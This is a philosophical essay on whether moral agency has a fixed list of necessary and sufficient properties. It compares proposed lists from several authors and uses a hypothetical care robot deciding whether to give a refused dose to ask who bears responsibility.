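# Is there a fixed list of properties that makes something a moral agent, and why are only some of them chosen for robots?

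## What is a moral agent, and what would a fixed list of its properties do?

A moral agent is an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example, and almost the only one that philosophers do not dispute. Moral agents can act badly. A murderer is a moral agent, which is why other people can blame him for the murder. Philosophers have used the term mostly in disputes about whether children, adults with psychopathy, corporations and, more recently, animals, robots and other artificial systems are moral agents. In all of these disputes, they need to know which properties make something a moral agent.

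The definition above follows Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), which more briefly defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action". The definition covers what moral agents can do and what others can hold them to. It leaves open the harder question of which properties make this possible, which a list of properties would answer.

"Agent" is a weaker term than "moral agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. In the loosest sense, anything that brings about a change in something else acts on it, as acid acts on metal, but philosophers usually mean the capacity for intentional action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause it in the right way. Trees don't meet this condition. Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness,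 and the criteria for moral agency* points out that a tree grows leaves without performing any act, whereas people and dogs both do things, although only people deliberate about their reasons. Whether dogs act intentionally is open to some dispute, since Donald Davidson, whose work laid the ground for the standard theory, thought that beliefs and desires require language and that dogs therefore have neither.

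A toddler who grabs another child's biscuit wants something and acts to get it, so the toddler is an agent. But toddlers are not moral agents because, as Semler observes, they lack moral concepts. Having these concepts requires some grasp of wrongness and, plausibly, of how a moral rule differs from a mere convention, but it doesn't require a correct moral theory. Dogs are usually not considered moral agents either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* groups animals with very young children as beings generally thought to lack the powers that responsibility requires.

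A toddler who pulls a lamp off a table is causally but not morally responsible for breaking it. The same can be true of an adult who flips a light switch and sets off an explosion that nobody had any reason to expect. The adult is still a moral agent but has an excuse for this one event, while the toddler needs no excuse because toddlers are not yet moral agents.

A moral patient is an entity that can be wronged, whether or not it can do wrong. It matters for its own sake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls having moral status. A dog has moral status if there is a reason not to hurt it for the dog's sake, and not only because its owner would be upset. According to *Moral Status*, a book chapter published by Cambridge University Press, a car has no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for it, and a vandal who scratches it wrongs the owner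 and not the car. Toddlers and dogs are moral patients but not moral agents, while a competent adult is both.

Moral agents are usually assumed to be a subset of moral patients, so that nothing could be an agent without also being a patient. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) stays neutral on this but sees no immediately obvious reason to rule out an agent that is not a patient. Human history offers no clear example, but a robot might be one, answerable for what it did to people even though nobody could wrong it.

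### The care robot and the skipped dose

A care robot is due to give a patient pain medication, and the patient asks to skip the dose. *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, gives this case one sentence before turning to military vehicles. The case is worth examining at more length, partly because it is ordinary.

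A human caregiver, they write, would consider risks, benefits and authority, and would consult other medical staff if necessary. Without the dose, the pain may come back in the night and be harder to control, but the drug may make the patient too drowsy to talk to a visiting daughter. A lucid adult can normally refuse a drug, but this patient may be confused, and a doctor may have left relevant instructions. If the robot withholds the dose and the patient spends the night in severe pain, or if it gives the dose over the patient's objection, the patient may have a complaint, which must be directed at someone or something.

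If the robot is a moral agent, the complaint can go to the robot, because the robot itself had a duty to treat the patient properly, in addition to any duty of the people who installed it. St Amant and colleagues borrow an account of responsibility in which others can demand that a responsible agent justify its actions, and can praise or blame it depending on how well it does so. On that account, the patient, or a nurse the next morning, could demand the robot's reasons and blame it if they were bad. Humans could still share the blame, just as a hospital can share the blame for what a badly supervised nurse does.

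If the robot is not a moral agent, it is a complicated instrument. A nurse can still ask it why it withheld the dose, but only as a diagnostic check, like reading the log of an infusion pump. Any blame belongs to people. In a military example, St Amant and colleagues trace it to those who plan and run an operation, build and check the machine, or design the procedures and training for working with it. On a hospital ward, their counterparts would be the managers and doctors who put the robot there, its engineers, and whoever wrote the rule for refused doses. These people are responsible only if they could have foreseen the moral side of what the robot would do and had an alternative that could have prevented the harm. If nobody met both conditions, the harm to the patient may be nobody's fault.

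The robot could behave the same way outwardly on both suppositions, withholding the same dose and saying the same words to the patient. Whoever handles the complaint therefore needs more than a recording of the night.

### What a list would settle

A list of properties could supply it, but only if the list is of the right kind. The differences between kinds of list matter later in this report.

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot occur without it. Air is necessary for human life, to use an example from Swartz's *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (1997). A condition is sufficient if it is enough to guarantee the thing. Air is not sufficient for life, since a person with plenty of air can die of thirst. Several conditions are jointly sufficient if anything that meets all of them is guaranteed to qualify. For example, a flat, closed figure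 is a square if it has exactly four straight sides, all the same length and joined at their ends, and four equal angles. Dropping any of these conditions removes the guarantee. Occasionally a single condition is both necessary and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only the people born within the sound of the Bow Bells.

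A fixed list for moral agency would have the same form as the list for squares:

x is a moral agent if and only if x has P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ.

With a fixed list of properties, we could decide a new case by checking it against the list. Coeckelbergh (2015) describes the reasoning as an inference that this entity has the property, anything with the property has the status, and so this entity has the status. He notes that discussions of machines as moral agents assume that status works this way. A list is most attractive when ordinary judgement can't settle the case. Semler imagines an extraterrestrial, TJ, who speaks English and gets along with people but whose insides are nothing like ours. Some of us would focus on the similarities and say that TJ is obviously a moral agent, while others would focus on the differences and say the opposite. A fixed list would settle TJ's case, and the care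 robot's, without relying on appearances.

If every item on a list is necessary but the items are not jointly sufficient, the list can rule out a candidate that lacks an item, but it cannot establish that any candidate is a moral agent. It is easy to mistake an incomplete list for a complete one, even on trivial subjects. Swartz describes a textbook that gave a handful of conditions for hearing music from a portable cassette player, such as good batteries and plugged-in earphones, and declared them jointly sufficient. His students kept finding more: the listener must not be deaf, must have the earphones on or be near them, and must not die before the music starts. Similarly, a robot that has every property on an incomplete list may still lack a necessary one that nobody has thought of.

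A list has the opposite defect when its items are jointly sufficient but not necessary. A scheduled flight will get a traveller from Calgary to Vancouver, but so will a train or a horse. Such a list can show that something is a moral agent, but not that something isn't. Semler warns about this defect in particular because philosophers' only undisputed example of a moral agent is the adult human. The properties that make humans moral agents are sufficient in the human case, but it does not follow that everything else needs the same ones.

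For the list to be usable in practice, someone must also be able to find out whether a candidate has the properties. This is a serious difficulty for phenomenal consciousness, a much-discussed property. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, from the inside, to be in it, as there is when pain hurts. Semler separates this from access consciousness, which means that information is available for use in memory, reasoning and the like. Suppose that the patient reports pain of eight out of ten. The care robot can store the number, compare it with last night's, weigh it against the risks of the drug and pass it on to the nurse. Access consciousness covers all of this, but even a full account of what the robot does with the number would not obviously settle whether there is anything it is like for the robot to register it.

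Philosophers make the gap vivid with the "zombie", an imaginary duplicate of a human being that functions in every way as a human does and has no phenomenal consciousness. It screams and pulls its hand off the stove, and nothing hurts. Since the zombie by stipulation behaves as a human would, no test of behaviour could tell the two apart. Semler takes access consciousness to be straightforwardly necessary for moral agency, so the live dispute concerns the phenomenal kind. ("Sentience" is sometimes a synonym for phenomenal consciousness and sometimes a narrower word, for feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant. Seeing a square is an experience, though for most people neither.)

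### Three claims in one sentence

"There is no fixed list of properties for moral agency" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them without noticing.

The claim that there is no fixed list can mean that philosophers have not agreed on one. We can check this by reading their work. It would be true even if one of the existing lists were exactly right and most philosophers had failed to see it. Semler argues against giving up the search, because a lack of consensus on the necessary conditions shows that more work is needed, not that there are no such conditions.

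Saying that there is no fixed list can mean that no single list serves every purpose for which we use the term "moral agent". Semler collects definitions that look interchangeable but differ. Haksar calls moral agents those who are "expected to meet the demands of morality", while Watson calls them those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters. Others mean beings that are answerable to other people, or that deserve praise and blame. A hospital deciding whether to leave a robot alone with patients cares mainly about competence. A complaints board deciding whether to blame the robot cares about answerability. Each might have a list that is complete for its purpose, and the two lists might differ. Behdadi and Munthe reviewed the debate over artificial moral agents in 2020, and Semler quotes their impression that the participants were using many different concepts and were in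 conflict much less than they supposed.

The strongest reading is that no correct list exists for any purpose. Establishing this would take an argument that moral agency does not depend on an entity's own properties. Disagreement among experts is not enough, and neither is the discovery that there are several ways of being a moral agent, because "has A and B, or else has C and D" is still a test that anyone can apply. Some philosophers hold relational views of this kind, which Semler describes and rejects. On these views, whether an entity belongs to the moral community depends on how existing members relate to it, and people then attribute the morally relevant properties to whatever they have already decided to treat as a member. If they are right, checking the care robot against any list of capacities gets the order backwards.

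These claims are largely independent. Philosophers could all agree on a list and be wrong. There could also be a correct list for each purpose even if philosophers constantly disagreed about all of them.

The difference matters to anyone who picks only a few properties for robots, such as autonomy, moral reasoning and responsiveness. If a correct list exists but people haven't agreed on it, the selection is a guess at part of that list and may omit something necessary. If different purposes call for different lists, the selection might be complete, but only for a purpose that its defenders have to state. If no correct list exists, a hospital that used the selection to decide who is responsible for the skipped dose would have to justify it by how it helps the people on the ward.

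## Which properties have philosophers proposed, and do the lists agree?

Himma claims that there is already a widely accepted list of two capacities, which are necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency. The first is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which requires at least being the direct cause of one's own behaviour. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you helplessly angry, for example, you have not freely chosen to lash out. The second is knowledge of right and wrong. Himma says this requirement is why we don't punish people whose psychosis keeps them from understanding the moral character of what they do.

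If Himma is right, there is a fixed list, and it has only two items, free choice and moral knowledge. But the evidence for a consensus is weaker than it looks. His abstract quotes definitions of a moral agent from two reference works, and both describe what others may expect of moral agents or hold them responsible for. Neither quotation mentions free choice or moral knowledge.

The list is also longer than two items. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, quote the definition from Himma's published paper, which has four clauses. A moral agent must be an agent, make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. Himma adds that each of the necessary capacities presupposes consciousness, so a robot without any inner life would fail his test although the word "consciousness" appears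 nowhere in it. (Behdadi and Munthe count him among those who require consciousness only for moral responsibility and not for moral agency, which is hard to square with his abstract.)

### What the reference works say

In *Moral agents*, one of the entries that Himma quotes, the philosopher Vinit Haksar (1998) describes moral agents as accountable for at least some of their conduct, subject to moral duties, and therefore open to praise and blame. Semler objects that something might have some of these features without the others, and that Haksar doesn't say whether a moral agent needs all of them. Using these features as a list is also circular, because accountability is what we wanted the list to explain. Telling a complaints board to check for accountability doesn't help it decide whether the care robot is accountable for the skipped dose.

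Haksar reports a dispute about what makes an entity accountable. A later part of his entry, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The inner life and the Kantian view* (1998), sets out the more demanding side. Kantians require an enduring self, an inner life, and free will in the strong sense that prior causes don't determine the choice. They would say that family members who pull you out of a burning house from affection are not exercising their moral agency at that moment, but would be if they acted from duty. Critics reply that this kind of freedom is incoherent, since a choice either results from factors outside the agent's control or is random.

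*Collectives and moral agency* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents an undemanding Humean view, on which we can praise or blame people as long as their conduct reflects their character. Groups can have lasting character traits too, so a corporation or a state could qualify. Haksar points out that we already make moral demands on such bodies, for example when we say that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ought to do more for poorer countries. But he says that even God could not send the IMF to hell, so such bodies could not be punished in every way a person might be.

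Watson's definition is closer to a list. It mentions moral competence, autonomy (self-determination and self-governance), and being answerable to others. Semler notes that Watson doesn't specify whether autonomy is a means to moral competence or part of what moral agency is. If it is only a means, a robot designer could reasonably ask whether another means would do.

### Longer lists

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, collect the conditions that other philosophers often mention: personhood, autonomy, self-awareness or consciousness, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the capability to experience emotions. Their list ends in "etc.", and they state that there is no consensus on the exact conditions. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes another passage of theirs that lists seven properties: intentionality, rationality, sentience,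 autonomy, normative understanding, sociality and personhood. This second list omits emotion and adds intentionality, rationality and sociality.

Hakli and Mäkelä suggest that such lists come from assuming that normal adults have whatever moral agency requires, so the proposed capacities closely resemble those of normal adults. Since most people also feel sure that robots are not moral agents, philosophers now have a motive to sharpen the conditions until they include the adults and exclude the robots. A list made in this way can't serve as independent evidence that robots fall short. Gudmunsen also criticises the method, because good theories sometimes overturn firm intuitions. For example, many people are surprised to learn that a tomato is a fruit. But Gudmunsen still holds on to the intuition that the average competent adult is a moral agent, because a theory that denied this would no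 longer be about moral agency.

In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) writes with robots in mind and lists embodiment, learning, empathy and an orientation toward the good. Her list looks quite unlike Himma's.

- The body doesn't have to look human, and the part that decides can be far away from the part that acts, but the decisions must have effects in the physical world.
- Learning means changing how one decides because of what happened before. Storing more data is not enough.
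- Empathy requires at least a rudimentary grasp that others have thoughts and needs of their own. A robot that rushes to the rescue must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack.
- An agent oriented toward the good aims at it and doesn't merely happen to bring it about.

DeBaets's last requirement, that a moral agent must desire to be moral, is difficult to accept as she puts it. She allows that a moral agent can be immoral, and we blame some murderers who have no desire to be moral. The requirement probably has to mean something weaker, such as being able to aim at the good.

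DeBaets also rejects several popular requirements, including complete freedom, humanlike consciousness, an immaterial soul and a sense of God. She thinks some intelligence and some rule-following are necessary but not enough. Rules conflict, and a machine that breaks down when they do is not a moral agent. A moral agent must also have at least some choice of which goods to pursue and how. This is in effect a fifth requirement, similar to Himma's free choice but weaker.

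Gudmunsen's shorter list requires a moral agent to be intentional (to have states such as beliefs and desires), responsive to moral reasons, and autonomous. Gudmunsen derives the list from two broader conditions that are meant to be uncontroversial. A moral agent must have the capacity to respond to moral reasons, over roughly the range that humans manage, and the capacity to be responsible for a sufficiently wide range of actions. An agent can have these capacities without using them. For example, Prometheus is still a moral agent when he is bound to his rock and can't do anything to be responsible for.

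Much of what this short list requires is contained in the word "agent". Gudmunsen gives seven conditions for being an agent at all, moral or not. For example, an agent must be part of an environment on which it acts, and its interactions must be able to change the rules by which it operates. Gudmunsen also describes agents as embodied systems. The body and the learning that seem unique to DeBaets are therefore in Gudmunsen's account too, as part of what makes something an agent.

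Semler proposes that moral agency requires four capacities: intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. The last two differ because someone could follow a moral rulebook, weigh each reason properly and act accordingly, without understanding why those reasons matter. She also considers adding moral motivation, which she says a desire for others to be well off could supply. She challenges those who think that moral agents must be conscious to name a further necessary capacity that requires consciousness, but she doesn't claim to have proved that her four capacities are jointly sufficient.

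### The lists side by side

Behdadi and Munthe divide the debate on artificial moral agents into two camps, the standard view and the functionalist view. Deborah Johnson defends the standard view, on which moral agency requires inner mental states, usually conscious ones. She requires that the agent's own beliefs, desires and other such states cause a bodily movement with some morally important effect. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend the functionalist view, on which the right behaviour and reactions are enough. Their criteria are interactivity, independence and adaptability. Gudmunsen reports that Christian List defines a moral agent as an agent that can make normative judgements about its choices and respond appropriately to them. Semler summarises Laukyte's conditions as rationality, interactivity, responsibility and personhood.

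In the table, N means that the author considers the property necessary, either on its own or as part of another necessary condition. R means that the author considers it relevant but not required, and "no" means that the author thinks moral agents can lack it. An empty cell means that the author doesn't address the property. A separate column covers sufficiency because it applies to a whole list of properties. Accountability has no column, for the reason given above.

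| | Control | Grasp of morality | Beliefs, desires or intentions | Phenomenal consciousness | Emotion or empathy | Body | Learning | Personhood | Jointly sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himma | N | N | N | N | R | | | | yes |
| Kantian view | N | N | | N | | | | N | |
| Humean view | N | | | no | | | | | |
| Watson | N | N | | | | | | | |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | N | R | R | R | R | | | R | |
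| DeBaets | N | N | N | no | N | N | N | | |
| Gudmunsen | N | N | N | no | R | N | N | | |
| Semler | N | N | N | no | no | | | | |
| Johnson | N | | N | N | | N | | | |
| Floridi and Sanders | N | | no | no | | | N | | yes |
| List | no | N | N | | | | | | yes |
| Laukyte | | N | N | | | | | N | |

Some cells in the table are judgement calls. Hakli and Mäkelä, for example, get an N for control because they argue that robots, as products of engineering, lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. For the other properties, they only report what people have suggested. Floridi and Sanders get a "yes" in the last column because, on Gudmunsen's reading, they count any agent in a morally charged situation as a moral agent.

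Ten of the twelve rows include some form of control, and eight include some grasp of morality. These are roughly Himma's two capacities, which gives some support to his claim about what people generally think. They also resemble the two requirements for responsibility, control and knowledge, that Hakli and Mäkelä trace back to Aristotle. But the knowledge Aristotle requires is awareness of what one is doing, while Himma requires knowledge of right and wrong. For example, an adult who flips a light switch and unforeseeably sets off an explosion knows right from wrong but isn't aware of setting off an explosion.

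Neither control of one's actions nor a grasp of morality is on every list. For List, control is a further condition of responsibility, not of moral agency. Johnson's list and that of Floridi and Sanders leave out a grasp of morality because, as Behdadi and Munthe observe, none of the three distinguishes moral agents from rational ones. Gudmunsen reads Floridi and Sanders more generously, arguing that a morally charged situation puts an agent in contact with moral reasons. I don't think this argument justifies the more generous reading.

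A thermostat that learns from experience is also in a morally charged situation when it is used in a ward for premature babies, but it responds only to temperature.

Seven rows list beliefs, desires or intentions as necessary, almost as many as list a grasp of morality, and only Floridi and Sanders reject them. Someone who picks autonomy, moral reasoning and responsiveness for robots therefore can't defend the choice by saying that these are what most of the lists share, and needs a separate argument for leaving out beliefs, desires and intentions.

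The lists differ most on consciousness, which three require and five do not. Only DeBaets requires empathy, and Semler denies that moral agents have to feel what others feel. Two lists require personhood, but Laukyte means only that the agent operates within a system of obligations, which is a much weaker condition than having a Kantian self. Three authors require a body, and none of the others argues against requiring one.

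Part of this division goes back to Kant, who emphasised reason, and Hume, who emphasised emotion. Semler distinguishes the rationalist views that follow Kant from the sentimentalist views that follow Hume. A third tradition, from Aristotle, doesn't fit the table well because it treats moral competence as a practical skill, and different agents can have different combinations of virtues to different degrees.

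The twelve rows are not a representative sample of philosophers, so the counts do not measure how widely philosophers accept each property. Nearly all of these authors also started from the same example, the adult human, and their agreement may partly reflect that.

### One name, several properties

The two columns with the most agreement also have the vaguest headings. "Control" covers Himma's free choice, the Kantian power to rise above one's own character, Watson's self-governance, and what Floridi and Sanders call autonomy, the ability to change state without an immediate outside cause. Behdadi and Munthe rename this last property "independence" because philosophers normally mean something stronger by autonomy. Semler instead says an agent has control if it would have decided differently had the moral reasons been different.

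Independence and Semler's control are distinct properties. If one were a stronger degree of the other, anything with the stronger would also have the weaker. An advice program that sits idle until a nurse asks it about a refused dose, but then weighs the reasons well and would change its answer if the reasons changed, has a good part of Semler's control and no independence. A care robot that starts its rounds by an internal clock and gives every dose regardless of what patients say has independence and none of Semler's control.

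The same thing happens with the grasp of morality. Gudmunsen imagines a person who can't speak and has no conceptual understanding of moral reasons, but whose sympathy, or refined mimicry of others, reliably leads to the right responses. This person is responsive to moral reasons in Gudmunsen's sense, but lacks the moral concepts that Himma and Semler both require. Conversely, Semler mentions the possibility that people with psychopathy apply moral concepts correctly but lack the motivation to act on them. Whether or not real psychopathy is like this, such a person would have the knowledge Himma requires but might have little of Gudmunsen's responsiveness.

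The columns also overlap. Semler counts control over one's decisions as part of responsiveness to moral reasons, so a single item on her list is marked N in both columns. Another author might list the same two abilities separately, as "autonomy" and "moral reasoning", and appear to require more than she does.

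## Why has no list been accepted as sufficient?

Philosophers who list the properties of moral agents often mean different things by "moral agent". Semler finds eight descriptions in use, including being competent, being answerable, being open to praise and blame, having moral obligations, having moral worth and being autonomous. A competent adult fits all eight, so in everyday life nobody has to choose between them. But properties that are sufficient for one description may not be sufficient for the others, so a critic with a different description in mind will find the list insufficient.

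### Doing wrong and being responsible

In her thesis, Semler separates two of these senses and gives each its own conditions. Suppose someone coerces Kanav into stealing a coworker's dog. We wouldn't hold Kanav responsible, but we would still say taking the dog was wrong. Semler infers that there could be agents who can act wrongly but can never be responsible for it. She calls them deontic moral agents, after the philosophers' word for judgements of right and wrong. Her examples include a child who punches a classmate and Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who kills animals and eventually a person without intending to, but has some idea that he has done wrong. These examples support her conclusion better than the stolen dog does, because Kanav is capable of responsibility but has an excuse.

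On Semler's account, deontic moral agents need only the capacity for intentional action and some moral concepts. Responsible moral agents also need the other two properties on her list, moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. The first two properties would therefore not be sufficient for being open to blame, even if they were sufficient for being able to do wrong.

Some disputes about machines shrink once we separate these senses. Behdadi and Munthe quote Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who think that to be a moral agent, a machine needs only to do the correct thing in a moral dilemma and justify it by an acceptable principle. The Andersons concede that being responsible also takes intentionality and some sort of free will. Himma requires free choice, but he is explaining whom we can hold accountable, so he and the Andersons may disagree mainly about what to call a moral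 agent. However, we normally think a moral agent's wrongdoing reflects on the agent, and Behdadi and Munthe point out that the Andersons' machine could perform an evil action that we couldn't attribute to it in this way.

Responsibility may come in several kinds. Gary Watson distinguished two in 1996, attributability and accountability. According to Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to you if it expresses who you are and where you stand on questions of value. You are accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on you because of it. Susan Wolf's fictional JoJo shows how an action might be attributable to someone who isn't accountable for it. An evil dictator raised JoJo to be a sadistic tyrant like himself, and JoJo is happy to be one. His cruelty expresses his values, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolf argues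 that it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to appreciate that what he does is wrong.

Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) adds a third kind of responsibility, answerability. You are answerable for something if it makes sense to ask you what reasons you think justify it. His later book, *Responsibility From the Margins*, gives each kind its own set of required capacities. If he is right, the conditions of responsibility form three lists rather than one.

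*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith, 2012), a reply to Shoemaker's paper with the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Smith discusses Shoemaker's example of a married couple, George and Martha. In one version, George ignores Martha's hints and buys her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she quietly gives up hoping. In the other, he has several affairs and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks that George is merely answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith asks us to imagine that Martha loses her temper about the flowers. George is the same man and has done the same thing, so her outburst can't have changed the kind of responsibility he has, and Smith concludes that the affairs are simply worse. I think this is a good objection if accountability depends on how people react.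 But as Smith notes, Shoemaker also defines accountability by the type of norm that someone has broken, which doesn't depend on Martha's temper.

Even if Smith is right, her unified account doesn't produce an agreed list. She ends by asking whether people are answerable only for what they choose, what they do intentionally, or what reflects their judgements, and she expects philosophers to keep debating this. Philosophers also disagree about JoJo. Some, called attributionists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think we can hold people like JoJo accountable despite their upbringing. They and Wolf seem to mean the same thing by holding someone responsible, but they disagree about what it requires.

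In *It's (almost) all about desert*, Rudy-Hiller traces the most stubborn disputes about responsibility to disagreement over the role deserved harm should play in the theory. This would explain why some lists are much more demanding than others. Smith observes that if being responsible meant deserving eternal damnation, we would almost certainly want much stricter conditions for it. Someone who thinks of blame as a kind of protest can accept weaker conditions.

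### Adults have every property at once

It is also hard to show that a list is sufficient, even if it is. The only undisputed examples of something with all four of Semler's capacities for responsible moral agency are adult humans, who also have feelings, phenomenal consciousness, a body, and a childhood spent among other people. Any of these might be part of what makes them responsible moral agents. Examining more adults won't help, because they have the extra properties too.

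Toddlers and lions are good evidence that desire, feeling, learning and a body are not jointly sufficient for moral agency. A toddler wants things, feels pain, learns quickly and has a body, but in Semler's example he shares his toys only because sharing gets him more time with his playmates, and he would stop if refusing worked better. A lion acts when it kills a gazelle, and we may feel sorry for the gazelle, but we don't think the lion has done wrong. These cases are much weaker evidence about which of the properties are necessary, because toddlers and lions also lack moral concepts, which alone could explain why they aren't moral agents.

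Older children are harder to use as evidence because they acquire moral concepts gradually. Semler holds that responsibility comes in degrees but the status of being able to act wrongly does not, though she allows that its boundary may be vague. But if that status depends on having moral concepts, and a four-year-old has half-formed ones, I don't see why the status couldn't be half-formed too.

To find out whether consciousness is necessary, we need something that has the other properties but lacks consciousness. Corporations are the best existing candidates. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, with judgements that we can't simply infer from those of their members. Suppose a hospital committee may override a patient's refusal of a drug only if the patient is confused and the drug is safe for her.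 Its three members vote as follows.

| | Is the patient confused? | Is the drug safe for her? | Override the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | yes | no | no |
| Third member | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from them. A committee that has to give coherent reasons for its decisions therefore can't just count votes on every question. It could vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows, but then it would override the refusal even though two of its three members oppose this. List and Pettit also argue that a group can be fit for responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about that choice, and controls what it does.

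If they are right, the committee may be a responsible agent without having any conscious experience of its own. Semler notes, however, that its members are conscious, and defenders of a consciousness requirement can say that this makes group agency possible. She therefore doesn't rest her own argument on corporations.

To test whether a moral agent must be conscious, we would need something that has moral concepts and responds to moral reasons but is not conscious. A sufficiently advanced robot might qualify. But philosophers who think consciousness is necessary will say this robot is not a moral agent, and those who think it unnecessary will say it could be one. A case can test a list only if people can agree about the case without relying on the list, as they do with toddlers, and they can't do that with this robot.

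### What behaviour is evidence of

The standard and functionalist views also disagree about what a robot's behaviour shows. Suppose the care robot withholds a dose, the patient has a terrible night, and the robot apologises in the morning and calls a nurse sooner the next time. On the standard view, the apology and the change of conduct are at best signs of the inner states that moral agency requires. Johnson thinks that machines lack those states and that any intentionality they have comes from their designers. On the functionalist view, moral agency consists in responding in the right ways, so the behaviour doesn't have to be a sign of anything further. Better behaviour from the robot therefore can't settle the dispute.

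Floridi and Sanders base their argument for functionalism on how we treat one another. We can't directly access other people's mental states and have to go by what we can observe, so they conclude that we can do without a concept of moral agency that depends on hidden states. They move too quickly from how we detect something to what it is, since a fever is different from the thermometer reading we use to detect it.

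Behdadi and Munthe describe a position between the standard and functionalist views, taken from Linda Johansson's 2010 work on robots. Johansson accepts that moral agents need beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness, but proposes that we treat anything with the usual observable signs of these *as if* it had them. This removes much of the practical reason for adopting functionalism, since we could keep the traditional concept and still treat a machine that shows those signs as a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that the dispute between the two views has limited importance for how we should treat machines.

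I think they underestimate how much it matters, because not everyone on the standard side would accept Johansson's proposal. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that even if a robot's decisions always matched human moral decisions, the robot would not be making them for the right reasons. Behdadi and Munthe reply that this begs the question unless there is independent support for the claim that machines can't have practical wisdom. They accept that an appeal to phenomenal consciousness is harder to dismiss.

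They also suggest erring on the side of inclusion, since excluding a real moral agent is worse than including something that isn't one. A similar policy is more attractive for moral patients, where a mistaken exclusion could mean ignoring real suffering, than for moral agents. If the hospital wrongly blames the robot for the patient's night, the people who installed it may escape blame they deserve.

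### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate is stuck for several reasons. Participants use different concepts of moral agency, often without explaining them. They also put too much weight on consciousness, mostly because they think it is necessary for other features, such as rationality or moral competence. Behdadi and Munthe think we could understand most of these features as dispositions to respond in certain ways, which a machine could have.

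Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far machines ought to take part in human practices that normally involve moral agents, instead of asking what the conditions for moral agency are and whether machines meet them. They think we could do this without using the term "moral agent". On the ward, the hospital would ask whether the robot may withhold a dose without calling a nurse, whether patients should take their complaints to it, and whether an inquiry should give its explanations any weight. It could say yes to one and no to the others. Behdadi and Munthe cite Sven Nyholm, who proposes that machines share agency and responsibility with the people they work with, and John Sullins, who compares robots to dogs that people breed and train for particular jobs. For very advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe think a better comparison is how we gradually change our view of children's responsibility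 as they grow up.

One objection is that the hospital still needs conditions for deciding whether the robot should take part in a practice. Behdadi and Munthe themselves speak of evaluating what we should require of humans and machines. They also admit to a "demarcation problem", which arises only for someone who is still looking for criteria. Any criterion strict enough to keep machines out may exclude some humans who belong in the practice, while any criterion that lets in all the right humans may also let in some machines that don't belong.

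Semler makes a related objection to views that base moral standing on relationships, and she thinks Behdadi and Munthe's proposal is similar in spirit. The relationships themselves seem to rest on capacities, or on a mistake about them. People who keep pigs as pets often come to think more highly of a pig's moral status, but they can have such a relationship with a pig only because pigs are intelligent and able to learn. Someone who has grown attached to a voice on the telephone will change her mind when she discovers it is an automated response.

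But Behdadi and Munthe's question also adds some new conditions. Whether the robot should be free to withhold a dose depends partly on whether a nurse is on duty and how much harm a wrong decision could do, and neither of these is a property of the robot. So their question is an improvement for deciding what tasks to give a machine.

Justifying a practice by its benefits works less well for blame, because it might sometimes give us reason to blame people who have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as a particularly strong criticism of some older theories that justify blame by its good effects. Behdadi and Munthe raise a similar worry when they ask whether we should hold infants responsible if doing so were socially useful. The natural reason not to is that infants don't understand what they are doing, but this reason appeals to a capacity, which is the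 sort of condition we were supposed to stop looking for.

### Overlapping likenesses

Moral agents might have no single set of properties in common, in which case there is no list to find. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what all games share. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall has neither, and patience has no opponent. Wittgenstein finds only overlapping similarities, like those in build, eye colour and temperament among members of a family. If "moral agent" works like "game", then a search for properties that are each necessary and together sufficient will fail.

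The disagreement between philosophers' lists doesn't show that moral agents, like games, lack a shared set of sufficient properties. The lists are rival theories of moral agents, and theories can differ even if moral agents don't. To support the comparison with games, we would need several clear examples of moral agents that don't share such a set. The only undisputed moral agents are competent adult humans, who have a great deal in common. Corporations might be moral agents of a different sort, but whether they are moral agents at all is disputed.

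The comparison also has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a moral agent needs enough of certain properties, say any four out of six, and the hospital could still check its robot against that rule. In the stronger form, no such rule is complete, because we extend the concept to new cases by their likeness to old ones. Wittgenstein took the stronger view of games, and dismissed joining all the alternatives into one long "either/or" as playing with words. But likeness is a risky guide for deciding whom to blame. A robot with a kind face and a soothing voice is like a nurse in some ways, so we would still have to decide which likenesses matter, and a general rule for deciding that would be another list.

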